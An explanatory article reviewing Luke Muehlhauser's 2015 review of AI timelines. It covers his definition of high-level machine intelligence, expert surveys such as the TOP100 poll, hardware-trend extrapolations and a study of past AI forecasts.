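# Luke Muehlhauser's review "What Do We Know about AI Timelines?"

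## Why the review was written and what it tried to forecast

Luke Muehlhauser's *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* is a short review of the evidence on when artificial intelligence might match human workers. He published it on 12 October 2015 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker. An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Muehlhauser's answer to the question in the title was "very little". He thought expert surveys and trends in computing were weak evidence that AI would match human workers some time in the 21st century, and his own estimate ranged from about 10 to 120 years. Few forecasters before 2015 had carefully defined the level of ability they were predicting, so Muehlhauser had to address that problem before he could assess any dates.

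### The grantmaker's question

The Open Philanthropy Project began as GiveWell Labs, part of the charity evaluator GiveWell. It later operated as Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving, according to the editor's note on Beckstead's *Differential Technological Development* (2015). In 2015 its staff were choosing which causes to fund, and risks from advanced AI were a candidate. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, published in August 2015, was a "shallow overview", meaning that staff stopped after a fixed time even if questions remained. Staff later described it in Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* as their first brief look at the area.

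Timing mattered because research that a donor paid for in 2015 might prove redundant, an objection GiveWell raised against its own case. The largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and by then people would understand them better and more researchers would be working on them. This objection is stronger if the danger is further off. GiveWell replied that some risks might arrive sooner. Many researchers in a recent survey had put a 10% probability on AI that could do most human jobs within ten years, though GiveWell had not vetted their judgments. GiveWell also argued that safety research takes years to mature and ought to be mature before the systems it concerns exist, and that early money might shape the field permanently even if advanced AI was decades away.

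The argument about shaping the field holds whether advanced AI is near or distant, but the argument that danger might come soon depends on a forecast. GiveWell listed how soon advanced AI might arrive as its first question for further investigation, and Muehlhauser's review took up that question two months later. Strong evidence that such AI was more than a century away would have made waiting look sensible, while strong evidence that it was less than ten years away would have made the work urgent. GiveWell did not expect either kind of evidence, and had already written that confident forecasts in this area were difficult or impossible.

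### The author, his method and his revisions

Muehlhauser had worked in the small field he was reviewing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, asked him to become its executive director in 2011. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2015) announced that he was leaving for a research post at GiveWell, starting on 1 June 2015, and promised to keep supporting MIRI with money and advice. The review appeared a little over four months after he started. GiveWell's August report listed MIRI among the few organisations already working on AI risk. These ties are a fair reason to check the forecast for a bias towards early dates, but it shows little sign of one, since its upper end is more than a century away. Muehlhauser has stayed with the grantmaker and now leads its work on AI governance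 and international policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*.

He had also answered the question once before, in "When Will AI Be Created?", which MIRI published on its blog on 15 May 2013 (MIRI, 2013). That week, writers at *Mother Jones*, *Forbes* and *The Economist* were all discussing human-level AI, which Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* expected by 2040. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online study guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes the post. Muehlhauser argued that surveys probably over-sampled optimists, that experts tend to be bad at this kind of prediction, and that extending hardware trends leaves out software. Shocks such as the end of Moore's law (the long, steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) could move the date either way. He concluded that nobody should be confident that human-level AI would arrive in under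 30 years, or that it would take more than 100.

The 2015 estimate has much the same shape as the one in Muehlhauser's 2013 post, which also supplied the review's list of possible disruptions. The review gave Open Philanthropy an update, based on newer data, of a position he had held for at least two years.

Muehlhauser did no literature search for the page, though people often call it a literature review. He had followed the forecasting of human-level AI closely since 2011 and felt he already knew where to find most of the best recent work. Much of that work came from AI Impacts, a project on which Katja Grace and Paul Christiano collected and analysed AI forecasts, and Muehlhauser acknowledged relying on it heavily. Of the 48 entries in his original list of sources, 22 are AI Impacts pages.

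A proper search might not have turned up much more. In *How AI timelines are estimated*, Grace (2015) called her own list of existing analyses short, even though she had set a low bar for inclusion, and attributed this partly to "the world's neglect of worthy research". But the review relied on very few people. AI Impacts built on earlier work by MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the futurists Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, so an error at any stage could reach the review without being independently checked.

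One of the three revisions seems to be a small example of this. In July 2016, Muehlhauser cut a phrase about experts and novices from a passage he had quoted from Grace, and he added to his sources an AI Impacts page on an error in a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala.

The two earlier revisions changed more. In April 2016 Muehlhauser rewrote the section on computing trends. He had originally called it "interesting" that these trends agreed so closely with expert opinion (Muehlhauser 2015), but he changed this to "a bit interesting" and added that the method deserves very little weight. In May 2016 he added a section on past AI forecasts, which drew on a longer companion study. The conclusion stayed the same, word for word, through all three revisions. This is slightly awkward because the closing paragraph still relies on both surveys and hardware trends, even though he had downgraded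 the trends in April. His claim was so weak, though, that it would probably hold without them.

### Defining high-level machine intelligence

Muehlhauser chose to forecast what machines would be able to do rather than how they would do it, because abilities are what matter for weighing risks and benefits. He also thought abilities were easier to predict over long periods, because economic incentives favor a useful capability more strongly than any particular way of achieving it. For example, he suggested that it is probably easier to predict what a given amount of computation will cost in 20 years than the design of the chips that will perform it.

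Muehlhauser started from the definition of the capability in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports a poll of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, as AI able to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They coined the term because "human-level intelligence" was vague and provoked resistance, and "artificial general intelligence" would have tied the poll to one camp of researchers.

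The new term was also unclear. One expert wrote back to object that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they might have done better to specify "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people do. These differ because a machine that mastered only the largest occupations might cover a big share of the workforce but a tiny share of the list.

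Muehlhauser tightened the definition with four parameters. An HLMI, in his version, is a machine that meets all of these conditions:

- it can do 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists;
- it performs at least as well as the median-skilled person who does the job for pay;
- it needs no more than six months of training;
- it costs no more than 10,000 times as much as that person.

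Counting occupations settles what "most" means. The second condition replaces the typical human with the typical practitioner, which sets a much higher standard for skilled work because a typical human would make a very bad surgeon. The list of occupations also includes much manual work, so a system that could only read, write and calculate would not qualify, however well it did those things.

The cost limit is the least intuitive of the four. If a worker costs $30 an hour, a machine could cost $300,000 an hour and still qualify, though no employer would buy it. HLMI in this sense marks what is technically possible, and the first such machine might displace nobody for years. If its running costs halved every two years, it would take about 27 years to become as cheap as the worker. AI Impacts (2014) notes the same ambiguity in ordinary usage, where "human-level AI" can mean a machine that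 reproduces human work at any price or one cheap enough to replace the human.

Muehlhauser did not claim his numbers were the right ones. He offered two alternatives, one for readers who cared mainly about the job market and one for those who cared mainly about loss of control, meaning AI that people can no longer direct or stop.

| Parameter | HLMI | Job market | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
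| Occupations | 95% of those on the US list | 70% | A chosen few, such as AI research, computer security, negotiation and intelligence analysis |
| Skill to match | Median worker | Median worker | 90th-percentile worker |
| Training time | Up to 6 months | 12 months | One month |
| Cost | Up to 10,000 times the human cost | Human cost | Any |

These are three different forecasting questions, and their answers could be decades apart. The job-market version covers fewer occupations and allows slower training, but its cost limit is 10,000 times lower. The loss-of-control version doesn't require the machine to be broadly capable or cheap, because one that outperformed nine in ten professionals at AI research and computer security would be a serious worry even if it was very expensive to run and couldn't do other jobs, such as cutting hair.

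Open Philanthropy arguably most needed a date for that last version. In August, GiveWell had discussed loss of control at greater length than any other danger, and had also noted that narrower AI might change the world before fully general AI existed. But the experts in the best available survey had given dates for Müller and Bostrom's HLMI, which is much closer to the first column of the table.

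### Forecasts with different targets

Muehlhauser precisely defined what he was forecasting, but almost nobody else had. Averaging forecast dates is meaningful only if they refer to the same event, but published forecasts "might have been trying to forecast radically different things", and he saw no clear way to combine them.

Earlier polls, several of which Müller and Bostrom describe, asked about very different targets. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence; 41% of those who voted chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Three years later, Baum and colleagues asked 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence about three milestones. The group saw an even chance of AI passing a third-grade school exam by 2030, passing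 the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's) by 2040, and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. Changing the target therefore moved the same group's answer by up to 15 years. Both the target and the group polled differed between the two conferences, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the difference in answers.

Later surveys kept the term HLMI but changed its meaning. According to AI Impacts, the 2016 and 2022 expert surveys defined it as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a far stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's, and stricter than Muehlhauser's on both breadth and cost. Comparing HLMI dates from 2013 and 2022 therefore doesn't show whether experts have changed their minds, because the dates refer to different events.

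Muehlhauser blamed vague definitions for the difficulty of pooling forecasts, but AI Impacts' 2023 survey suggests that respondents also react to a question's framing, in ways that a tighter definition would not remove. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports that the machine learning researchers surveyed gave an even chance of machines outperforming humans at all tasks by 2047, and at all occupations by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that met the first description should also meet the second, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. Treating the questions as two phrasings of one and merging the answers gives a median of 2073, which neither question produced.

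Any definition that is met only when machines can do every job on a long list has a further problem, because machines do not acquire all skills at the same rate. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, pointed out that a "human-level" AI built in 2015 would be much better than any human at arithmetic from its first day. The same would be true of many other skills. Muehlhauser expected that by the time a machine reached median performance in the last occupation needed to make up the 95%, it would be "vastly superhuman" at many or most of the others. Much of what a funder would worry about, or hope for, could therefore happen before HLMI.

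Muehlhauser thought AI might seem to observers to "woosh" past most milestones of this kind, unless the abilities that matter most for improving AI were the last to reach human level. Machines that became good at AI research early could quickly speed up progress on the remaining milestones, but this help would come too late if AI research were the last milestone reached. Even then, he added, a "fast takeoff" was possible, meaning a rapid climb from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. He did not settle whether the climb would be fast, and referred readers to Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI for the case that it would be and to Grace for an argument that it would be slow.

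## The 2015 evidence from expert surveys and computing trends

After defining HLMI, Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence about when it might arrive, most of which came from expert polls and the falling price of computation. He gave the polls some weight and the computing trends very little, and otherwise relied on his own judgment of what AI systems still could not do.

### The TOP100 survey

Pollsters had been asking experts this kind of question since 1972, when Donald Michie surveyed British and American computer scientists, but Muehlhauser set nearly all the polls aside. In some, most respondents were not AI scientists. Others mainly reached people who were already working towards human-level AI or were enthusiastic about it. Some had no objective rule for choosing respondents: the 2006 anniversary poll sampled whoever attended the conference, and the economist Robin Hanson asked people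 he happened to talk to.

In his view, only the TOP100 survey was free of all three faults. This part of Müller and Bostrom's poll went to the 100 most cited living AI scientists. They took the names from Microsoft Academic Search in May 2013, replaced authors who had died, and searched the web for email addresses. Twenty-nine people replied.

The TOP100 may not have been the only group without the three faults. Müller and Bostrom also polled the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers and did not clearly have any of them. Its weakness was a response rate of about 10%. Leaving it out made little difference, since its median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2050, the same as the TOP100's. Pooling all four groups would have made more difference, since the pooled median was 2040. Of the 170 responses, 72 came from people at conferences on artificial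 general intelligence, the most optimistic group.

The questionnaire asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". It then asked by what year they thought there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI existed. They could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, or tick a box marked "never".

| Probability of HLMI | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation |
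|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

The figures in the review match those in the published paper. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the TOP100 group's 50% date as 2040, but its TOP100 row repeats the combined results for all four groups.

The means are much later than the medians because respondents could name years centuries away but none before 2012. If one person in a group of 29 makes an already late answer a thousand years later, the mean rises by about 34 years and the median does not change. The median therefore better represents a typical respondent, while the mean and standard deviation reflect the few people who expected a very long wait.

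The medians leave out some of the respondents' doubt because Müller and Bostrom excluded "never" answers from their averages. Across the four groups, 28 of the 170 respondents answered "never" to the 90% question. Counting those 28 as later than any date would shift the pooled median to roughly the 60th percentile of the dated answers. Respondents also had to assume undisturbed science, ignoring wars, economic collapse and anything else that might stop research, so a forecast without that assumption should be later.

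Muehlhauser read the medians as a strong prediction of HLMI within 50 years, although the 90% date was 55 years away when he wrote. He also stressed how widely the experts disagreed.

### Missing respondents and default answers

Seventy-one of the 100 scientists had not replied, and they might have been the sceptics. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI in another of the groups, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. To check whether the non-respondents were more sceptical, Müller and Bostrom picked 17 of those in the TOP100 group at random and pressed them by personal email. Two answered, and both expected HLMI earlier than the group had. The published differences imply that, on average, the two gave it a 10% chance by 2015, a 50% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2030.

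Muehlhauser called this "some evidence" against a large bias towards early dates, while admitting that it wasn't much. It is very thin, because the other 15 didn't reply even when pressed, and if scepticism kept people from replying, the most sceptical would be among them. The invitation probably discouraged sceptics further, since it told the scientists that their answers would appear in a book called *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Invitations to later surveys were less revealing. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid people to take part, although just 15% of those they contacted did.

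A second worry, which would remain even if every scientist had replied, is that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years by default. Ten years feels like the soonest reasonable guess when nobody can see a clear path, and more than 50 feels overconfident unless one can name a specific obstacle. Muehlhauser judged by eye from Katja Grace's chart of published forecasts and survey results that the median forecast had moved later by about one year per calendar year, which is what default answers would produce. He suggested checking whether old forecasts of space flight, self-driving cars or quantum computers had shifted in the same way.

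He still thought the surveys were somewhat informative, because experts could have agreed that HLMI was at least a century away but did not. This defence is weaker if he was right about default answers, because people who avoid dates beyond 50 years for fear of sounding overconfident would not have agreed on a century, whatever the evidence.

Muehlhauser also reported Grace's concerns that optimists are more likely to enter the field and that forecasts of early dates are more likely to be published. Grace also noted that individual predictions ranged over about a century, so many had to be wrong, though the overall spread could still be informative.

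Muehlhauser wanted someone to repeat the TOP100 survey every three to five years, perhaps with 300 scientists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports results from the AI Impacts surveys, which defined HLMI more strictly. Researchers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026 of when most of the institute's panel would agree that artificial general intelligence, defined by non-physical work alone, existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050.

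The expected date has stopped moving further away, and between 2022 and 2023 it moved much closer. Yet each of these four dates is between 24 and 45 years after the survey that produced it, which is still within the 10-to-50-year range. There is also direct evidence that respondents are not firmly committed to such dates. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents to name the year for a given probability and the other half to give the probability for a given year. Those who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the others put it 34 years away. The TOP100 scientists had also named years, the format that yields earlier dates.

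### Extending the price of computation

Muehlhauser looked beyond expert opinion partly because of Mullins (2012), the most exhaustive study he had seen of how past technology forecasts turned out. He cited it as suggesting that forecasts from quantitative trends are usually more accurate than expert judgment or any other method. That advantage may not carry over to HLMI. Past prices of computation are a reasonable basis for forecasting future prices, but forecasting when HLMI will arrive also requires a claim about how much computation it needs.

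The usual method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain performs, typically in operations per second.
2. Measure how fast the price of computation has been falling, and assume that it will go on falling at that rate.
3. Choose a price that seems affordable, and read off the year in which a brain's worth of computation will cost that much.

Suppose that a brain's worth of computation now costs 1,000 times the chosen price, and that prices halve every two years. Ten halvings reduce the price by a factor of 1,024, so it would reach the chosen level in about 20 years. If the brain turns out to perform 1,000 times more computation than the forecaster assumed, it would take about 40 years.

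The results that Muehlhauser took from AI Impacts vary accordingly. A method associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec implied that computing power equal to a brain's was already available for about $3 an hour. In 2009, Moravec had predicted that a machine with that much power would cost $1,000 between 2029 and 2039. AI Impacts also used estimates from a workshop on whole brain emulation, the idea of reproducing a particular brain in software. Those estimates implied that an AI might compete with a person earning $100 an hour by a date between 2027 and 2055. Another estimate gave a date of around 2019, and a further one gave a range of 2042 to 2087.

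These calculations also use different prices, none of which is the one in Muehlhauser's definition. His HLMI could cost 10,000 times as much as the worker. If the price of computing halves every two years, allowing that higher cost moves the dates about 27 years earlier. The workshop's range of 2027 to 2055 would become 2000 to 2028, and the hardware for HLMI might have existed well before he wrote the review. HLMI did not exist in 2015, so either the brain estimates were too low or something other than hardware was missing.

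Muehlhauser listed four weaknesses in the approach:

- Nobody knows how much computation the brain performs, and the estimates he had seen differed by many orders of magnitude.
- The brain does not work much like today's computers, so a count of operations per second may not describe it well.
- Better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware, and more hardware can make up for cruder algorithms, so no single amount of computation corresponds to a given ability.
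- Most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck.

He illustrated the last point with honeybees. Computers had probably matched the computing power of a bee's brain for some time, but nobody could build a tiny robot that survived outdoors, found its own energy and built a home with others. Some forecasters added extra years for the difficulty of software, but every such allowance he had seen appeared to be based on intuition. Forecasters used hardware trends largely because people had measured them, and he knew of very few studies that tracked software performance over time.

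All four weaknesses were already in the October 2015 text, so they don't explain why the April 2016 rewrite was so much harsher. In October, Muehlhauser reported that most people who did this exercise expected human-level hardware to cost $1 million at some point between "a few years ago" and about 2055. A footnote shows that this range depended partly on his choices. He counted Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's estimates from supercomputer prices, the latest of which was 2044, but not their estimates from consumer hardware prices. The April version replaced the claim about what most people found with the AI Impacts examples, which run to 2087.

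The review also added an argument that Muehlhauser thought was perhaps the most important. The trends measure operations per second, which doesn't capture much of what improves AI, including better algorithms and some benefits of specialised chips. Hardware and software advances are also hard to separate. People often credit recent progress in deep learning to algorithms that happened to suit graphics processors, which engineers had built for other purposes. He saw no clear way to extrapolate a trend for advances like these. The verdict that the method deserves "very little weight" uses "we", while most of the page uses "I", so colleagues may have shared it.

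Both versions note that the extrapolations agree closely with expert opinion. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the extrapolations range from "already" to 2087 and would agree with almost any survey. The two kinds of evidence also may not be independent. Muehlhauser had the impression that the hardware forecasts of Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had been well known for years and might have strongly influenced the experts' answers. If a scientist says 2050 because Kurzweil's charts point to the 2040s, the scientist's answer and the charts are not separate pieces of evidence.

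### Reasoning from missing abilities

A third approach is to list the abilities that HLMI seems to need and AI systems lack, then guess the shortest time in which researchers could supply them all. In Muehlhauser's example, someone thinks HLMI requires long-term memory, hierarchical planning (breaking a goal into smaller goals) and a way of combining logical reasoning with statistical learning, and concludes that it must be at least 20 years away. This gives an earliest date rather than a likely one, since the list may be incomplete.

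His second illustration was for people who consider video games a good measure of AI progress. In 2015 the most general AI system could not beat every game for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. Someone with this view might guess that AI would need at least another 15 years to reach human level on every PlayStation 3 game, and might ask to be told when a system had beaten *Grand Theft Auto V* using only the images on the screen.

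The Atari gap closed quickly. In March 2020, the AI laboratory DeepMind announced that its Agent57 system had beaten the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari test set, though the full Atari library is much larger. The 15 years allowed for the PlayStation 3 end around 2030.

Muehlhauser had not seen anyone support such lower bounds with much more than gut feeling, and he said his own reasoning was partly gut feeling too. Grace and colleagues later used a more explicit method. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. This estimate still depends on each researcher's sense of how far there is to go, and it assumes that the last part of the distance is no harder than the rest.

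Any steady projection can also fail if conditions change. Muehlhauser listed several possible disruptions:

- a tipping point in the incentives to develop AI;
- an end to Moore's law;
- researchers running out of easy discoveries;
- the collapse of society;
- a decision not to proceed, for instance because of safety concerns;
- a discovery in neuroscience that reveals how the brain produces general intelligence;
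- enhancement of human abilities, which would speed up research in many fields;
- quantum computing.

He thought the tipping point might already have begun when he first named it in 2013. Stuart Russell, an AI scientist at Berkeley, had argued that several uses of AI had become good enough to sell, so even small improvements were worth large sums and attracted more investment. Russell estimated that industry had probably invested more in AI over the previous five years than governments had since the field began. Most of the other disruptions have a clear effect, some making earlier dates more likely and others later ones, so together they are a reason to widen the range of dates rather than change the central one.

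### The 10-to-120-year interval

Muehlhauser could not narrow the range by finding out why experts disagreed, because almost none of them had explained their reasoning in enough detail to show where they disagreed. In conversation he could sometimes identify a premise that seemed to matter, such as what to learn from past failed forecasts, or how to project progress in a field that had received little funding for most of its history. But when he seemed to change someone's mind about the premise, they rarely changed their forecast. He concluded that the arguments people gave might not have influenced their forecasts at all, and said the same could be true of his own.

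That observation counts against another of his proposals, a Delphi-style exercise, in which experts typically see one another's answers and reasons and then revise their own. If experts rarely change their dates in response to reasons, the exercise might mostly record the same disagreement again.

Muehlhauser thought there was a 70% chance that HLMI would first appear in "something like 10–120 years", or between 2025 and 2135. The TOP100 medians give a much narrower range, with 80% of the probability in the 46 years between 2024 and 2070, while his 70% interval spans 110 years. Part of the difference may come from the survey's assumption that nothing would disrupt science, which he did not make.

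The remaining 30% covers both HLMI before 2025 and HLMI after 2135 or never. Muehlhauser did not say how he divided it. If he split it evenly, he gave HLMI about a 15% chance of arriving within ten years, a little more than the 10% that the median TOP100 scientist gave it by 2024. Yet he wrote on the same page that he could "confidently predict" there would be no HLMI in ten years, and few people would confidently rule out something with a 15% chance of happening. He may have put most of the 30% after 2135, or he may have used "confidently" loosely.

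Muehlhauser called his interval "unstable and uncertain" and explained in a footnote that the two words meant different things. It was unstable because, if he forgot his answer and was asked again, he might well say 15 to 90 years, or just as likely 10 to 150. Those answers correspond to 2030–2105 and 2025–2165, so the early end differs by five years and the late end by 60.

By "uncertain" he meant that he had little confidence in the probabilities themselves. He might give a 50% probability both to a coin landing heads and to a major European war in the next 40 years, but he would be very sure of the figure for the coin and not at all sure of the one for the war, because he had no clear way of working it out. He was similarly unsure of his 70% for HLMI.

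## The 2016 study of past AI forecasts

Muehlhauser's interval allows for human-level machines within a few decades. A common objection is that people have been forecasting this since the 1950s and AI is repeatedly over-hyped, so today's forecasts are probably too early as well. In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, a companion page from May 2016, Muehlhauser (2016) examined whether history supports this objection. How much to discount a new forecast depends on how often experts actually predicted HLMI too early, and on whether they arrived at their dates independently.

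For this study, Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI, then looked up the original sources of many well-known predictions to read them in context. He also tried to imagine what he would have believed if he had been forecasting AI at the time. He called the work incomplete and non-systematic. It concentrates on the earliest years, and he did not have time to read Margaret Boden's history of the field, perhaps the most substantial one he missed. The written record may also overrepresent optimists, because the vast majority of early AI publications give no timeline, and scientists who expected slow progress may have had less reason to publish one.

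### Early optimism and two famous quotations

Muehlhauser placed the peak of the hype between 1956, the year of the Dartmouth Conference that brought the first AI researchers together, and 1973. Some of those researchers thought HLMI might take only a couple of decades. Many believed that all intelligence relied on the same principles as great chess playing, so they would solve most of the problem by building a program that mastered chess. Many also expected to learn within a few years how people think.

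The AI pioneer Herbert Simon said in a 1957 talk that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", and that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

The mathematician I.J. Good gave the most explicit dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, with a range of 13 to 30. He thought such a machine could then design a better one, setting off an "explosion" of progress. In 1962 he expected all this by 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 forecast.

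Two of the most quoted forecasts are weaker evidence than they look. One is Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep, where Simon expected people to have a comparative advantage in some manual work, in operating earth-moving equipment and in services that depend on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubted that Simon was talking about anything like HLMI.

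That doubt is only partly justified. A worker who is worse than a machine at everything still has a comparative advantage in the job where the gap is smallest. Simon distinguished what machines could do "technologically" from what would make economic sense. Muehlhauser's definition of HLMI also separates the two, since it allows the machine to cost 10,000 times as much as the worker. Read literally, Simon's forecast was for HLMI by 1980, though he clearly did not expect machines to take every job.

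The other quotation may be an invention. In November 1970, *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot built at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Darrach made other mistakes in the article. He misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could roam the moon for months, when according to the historian Daniel Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor. Muehlhauser did not have a copy of the rebuttal. He was also cautious about Minsky's recollection of having expected intelligent machines in "four to four hundred years", because the earliest source he could find for it dated from 1981. Without the *Life* quotation, Minsky still looks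 optimistic, but on a timescale of a generation rather than three to eight years.

### Doubters in the 1960s

Many people at the time were unconvinced. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who took part at Dartmouth, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky and John McCarthy, another AI pioneer, tried to persuade John Pierce of Bell Labs to be more optimistic. Pierce, who had opened his lecture by admitting that he was no expert on computers, replied that he was "not at all converted". Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, and Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

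The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who later refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, wrote the most substantial critique, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), for RAND. Some histories describe it as badly misinformed, and Muehlhauser expected to agree, partly because Dreyfus had written his dissertation on Heidegger. After reading the report, Muehlhauser concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". His verdict is hard to check from the study because he had time only to report his impression, not to explain it, and he urged people to read Dreyfus for themselves.

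Muehlhauser was less sure that he would have listened to Dreyfus in 1965. He might have deferred to the experts who dismissed Dreyfus, or never opened a philosopher's report on computing. He could also have been put off by the loose wording of Dreyfus, who often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. Muehlhauser guessed that with fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists like Simon and Minsky, he might well have been swept up in the hype. With more than 40 hours, he thought, his views would probably have ended up closer to those of Shannon and Pierce. He couldn't test this guess because he already knew how the next 50 years had gone.

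The only expert poll from the period, Michie's 1972 survey, also suggests that the famous optimists were not typical by then. Michie asked 67 computer scientists when computers would reach adult human level. Of those who answered, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. The review quotes Katja Grace's summary that almost all of them expected to wait more than 20 years, which is hard to reconcile with the 27%.

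Michie's longest time limit passed in 2022 without a human-level machine, so about 59% of respondents were too optimistic. This supports the objection, but the largest single group, which expected a longer wait, was right. The respondents apparently did not say how confident they were, so a scientist who was nearly certain of success by 1992 counts the same as one who was guessing.

### The expert-systems boom

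Historians disagree about when the first "AI winter", a slump in funding and confidence, began. Some date it to 1973, when a critical report by James Lighthill led the British government to stop supporting AI research at all but two universities, but Nils Nilsson, an early AI scientist, described roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes". The historians Muehlhauser read agreed, however, that by the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard HLMI would be, and that few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility after that.

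The enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure orders for computers, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser thought this excitement was about commercial usefulness, though he called the evidence mixed. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but most of it was about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, on a panel where senior scientists warned against inflated expectations.

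The Fifth Generation project fits this interpretation less well, since Japan announced it in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Still, if Muehlhauser was broadly right, the 1980s did not produce a second round of failed HLMI forecasts, and the failures that matter for the objection come mostly from one period and a small number of people.

Muehlhauser also noted that the best-known collection of AI forecasts contains only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all based on computing power and apparently unrelated to expert systems. This is weak support because he went on to argue that the collection is unrepresentative.

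### Who made the 65 forecasts

The collection began at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. The institute and Muehlhauser commissioned and paid for it, according to *AI timeline prediction data*, the post that announced its release. AI Impacts edited the original 95 predictions down to 65, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. It removed duplicates, survey results and repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, and added some predictions it knew were missing. In *Update on all the AI predictions*, Grace (2015) reported knowing of no public predictions of AI beyond these 65 and the surveys.

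Muehlhauser sorted them by who had made them:

- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971;
- 18 came from a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, many of them on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4;
- 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, carried out in 2011 and 2012;
- the rest were "other".

The first three groups add up to 46, or about 70% of the 65. Muehlhauser's page lists 29 "other" forecasts, but that would make the total 75, so the correct figure must be 19.

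Estimates from 18 people who read and answer one another's messages are not independent. Kruel's interviewees were more varied, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier, but they answered much the same questions within two years, so their replies resemble a single survey. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI had created. Muehlhauser suspected that contractors with connections in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts.

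AI Impacts' comparisons support his suspicion. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for researchers working on artificial general intelligence and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who volunteered a public prediction also tended to name dates about a decade earlier than similar people did in surveys. A collection of public statements will therefore make the field look more optimistic than it is.

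The pioneers were unusually optimistic even by that standard. AI Impacts found that all six predictions made before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away, while the median for the whole collection was 30. The probability of all six falling below the median by chance is (1/2)^6, or 1.6%, though six forecasts is a small sample.

### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, had already compared the 62 expert forecasts among the original 95 predictions with the 33 non-expert ones, and saw no difference between the two groups. About 34% of the expert forecasts and 39% of the non-expert forecasts put AI 16 to 25 years away. If that comparison had been sound, it would have suggested that knowing about AI does not help anyone forecast it.

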